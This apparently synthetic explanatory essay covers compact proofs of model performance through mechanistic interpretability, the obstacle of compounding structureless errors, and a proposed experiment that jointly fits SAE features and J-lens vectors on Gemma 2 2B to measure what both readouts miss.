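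A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers. Running such a model on every input would prove how accurate it is. With four positions and 64 possible numbers, this takes about 17 million runs, and each extra position multiplies the total by 64.

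An explanation of how the model works can shorten the proof. Suppose the model attends to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. A researcher could use the weights to check these two steps separately, then work out how often both must succeed without trying every combination.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general procedure, which Wu et al. and Jaburi et al. later used. A program called a verifier takes the model's weights and an explanation, and returns a guaranteed lower bound on the model's accuracy over a given distribution of inputs. A more faithful explanation gives a bound closer to the true accuracy and needs less computation.

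A proof of a model's accuracy puts an upper bound on the errors the unread part can cause, even if nobody knows what that part contains. If a verifier proves that the model is at least 95% accurate, whatever the explanation leaves out can cause errors on at most 5% of inputs.

The remainder also makes such proofs difficult. An explanation that describes the pattern in a set of weights leaves out small irregular deviations. Gross and colleagues identify the compounding of these "structureless errors" as a key obstacle. A worst-case proof has to assume that the errors combine as harmfully as possible. For example, if each of 20 layers could at worst double an error, an error of 0.001 could grow to about 1,000. In practice the errors would probably largely cancel out, but the proof can't assume this.

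The models in the original study had one layer of attention and no feed-forward networks or normalization. Even for these models, the researchers couldn't greatly shorten the part of the proof about what an attended token contributes to the output. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases. That might make larger models manageable, but it would weaken the protection against rare failures that averages lack.

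A proof also needs a precise statement to prove, and "the model never deceives its user" is harder to put in exact terms than "the output is the largest number."

### What escapes two readouts at once

A more practical step would be to combine the readouts and measure what the combination misses. That figure can't be calculated from the separate ones. If an SAE misses 15% of the variance and the J-space misses 90%, a combined fit could miss anywhere from 0% to 15%, because it can do at least as well as the SAE alone. Knowing that few SAE features align with the J-space isn't enough to calculate it either, since several features together might reconstruct a J-lens vector that none of them resembles.

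A simple method is to fit one readout and then fit the other to the remainder, but the result depends on the order. Suppose the state is (1, 1), readout A can use only the direction (1, 0), and readout B can use only (0.8, 0.6). If A goes first, 32% of the squared length remains after both fits, because A's weight stays fixed when B is fitted. If B goes first, 1.3% remains. Fitting both together leaves nothing, provided the weights can be negative.

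It is better to fit the two readouts together and choose the weights that minimize

‖h − b − (f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …) − (c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + …)‖²

Here the d_i are SAE features, the v_j are J-lens vectors and b is the SAE's offset. No weight may be negative, and the fit can use at most 60 features and 25 tokens.

Gemma 2 2B would be a suitable model. Google has released SAEs for it, and *JLence*, an independent software project, has reproduced the J-lens on it. A researcher could compare four fits on the same tokens, leaving out the first token of each text:

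| Vectors available to the fit | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| 60 SAE features | The error of the SAE alone |
| 60 SAE features and 25 J-lens vectors | The joint remainder |
| 60 SAE features and 25 vectors from an equally long random list | How much 25 extra vectors help by chance |
| 85 SAE features | Whether more features would help as much as the J-lens |

The first fit should use the same search method as the others, because an SAE's own encoder doesn't always produce the best weights. The researcher should also report the results with and without the dominant direction.

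These fits would measure only variance. To measure information, the researcher would train probes on the joint remainder for properties such as whether a statement is true, with random labels as a control. To measure causal effect, they would swap joint remainders between inputs with similar readouts and compare the results with those of random edits of the same length. The test should include ordinary text, sentences that require verb agreement, answers that depend on a passage, two-hop questions and code with hardcoded answers.

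If the swaps had no more effect than the random edits, the two readouts together would probably cover most of what those tasks need, though the result would still depend on which readouts were chosen. If the swaps changed answers in a consistent direction, the joint remainder would contain something the model uses that neither readout captures. The inputs with the largest changes would then be good places to try an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder.
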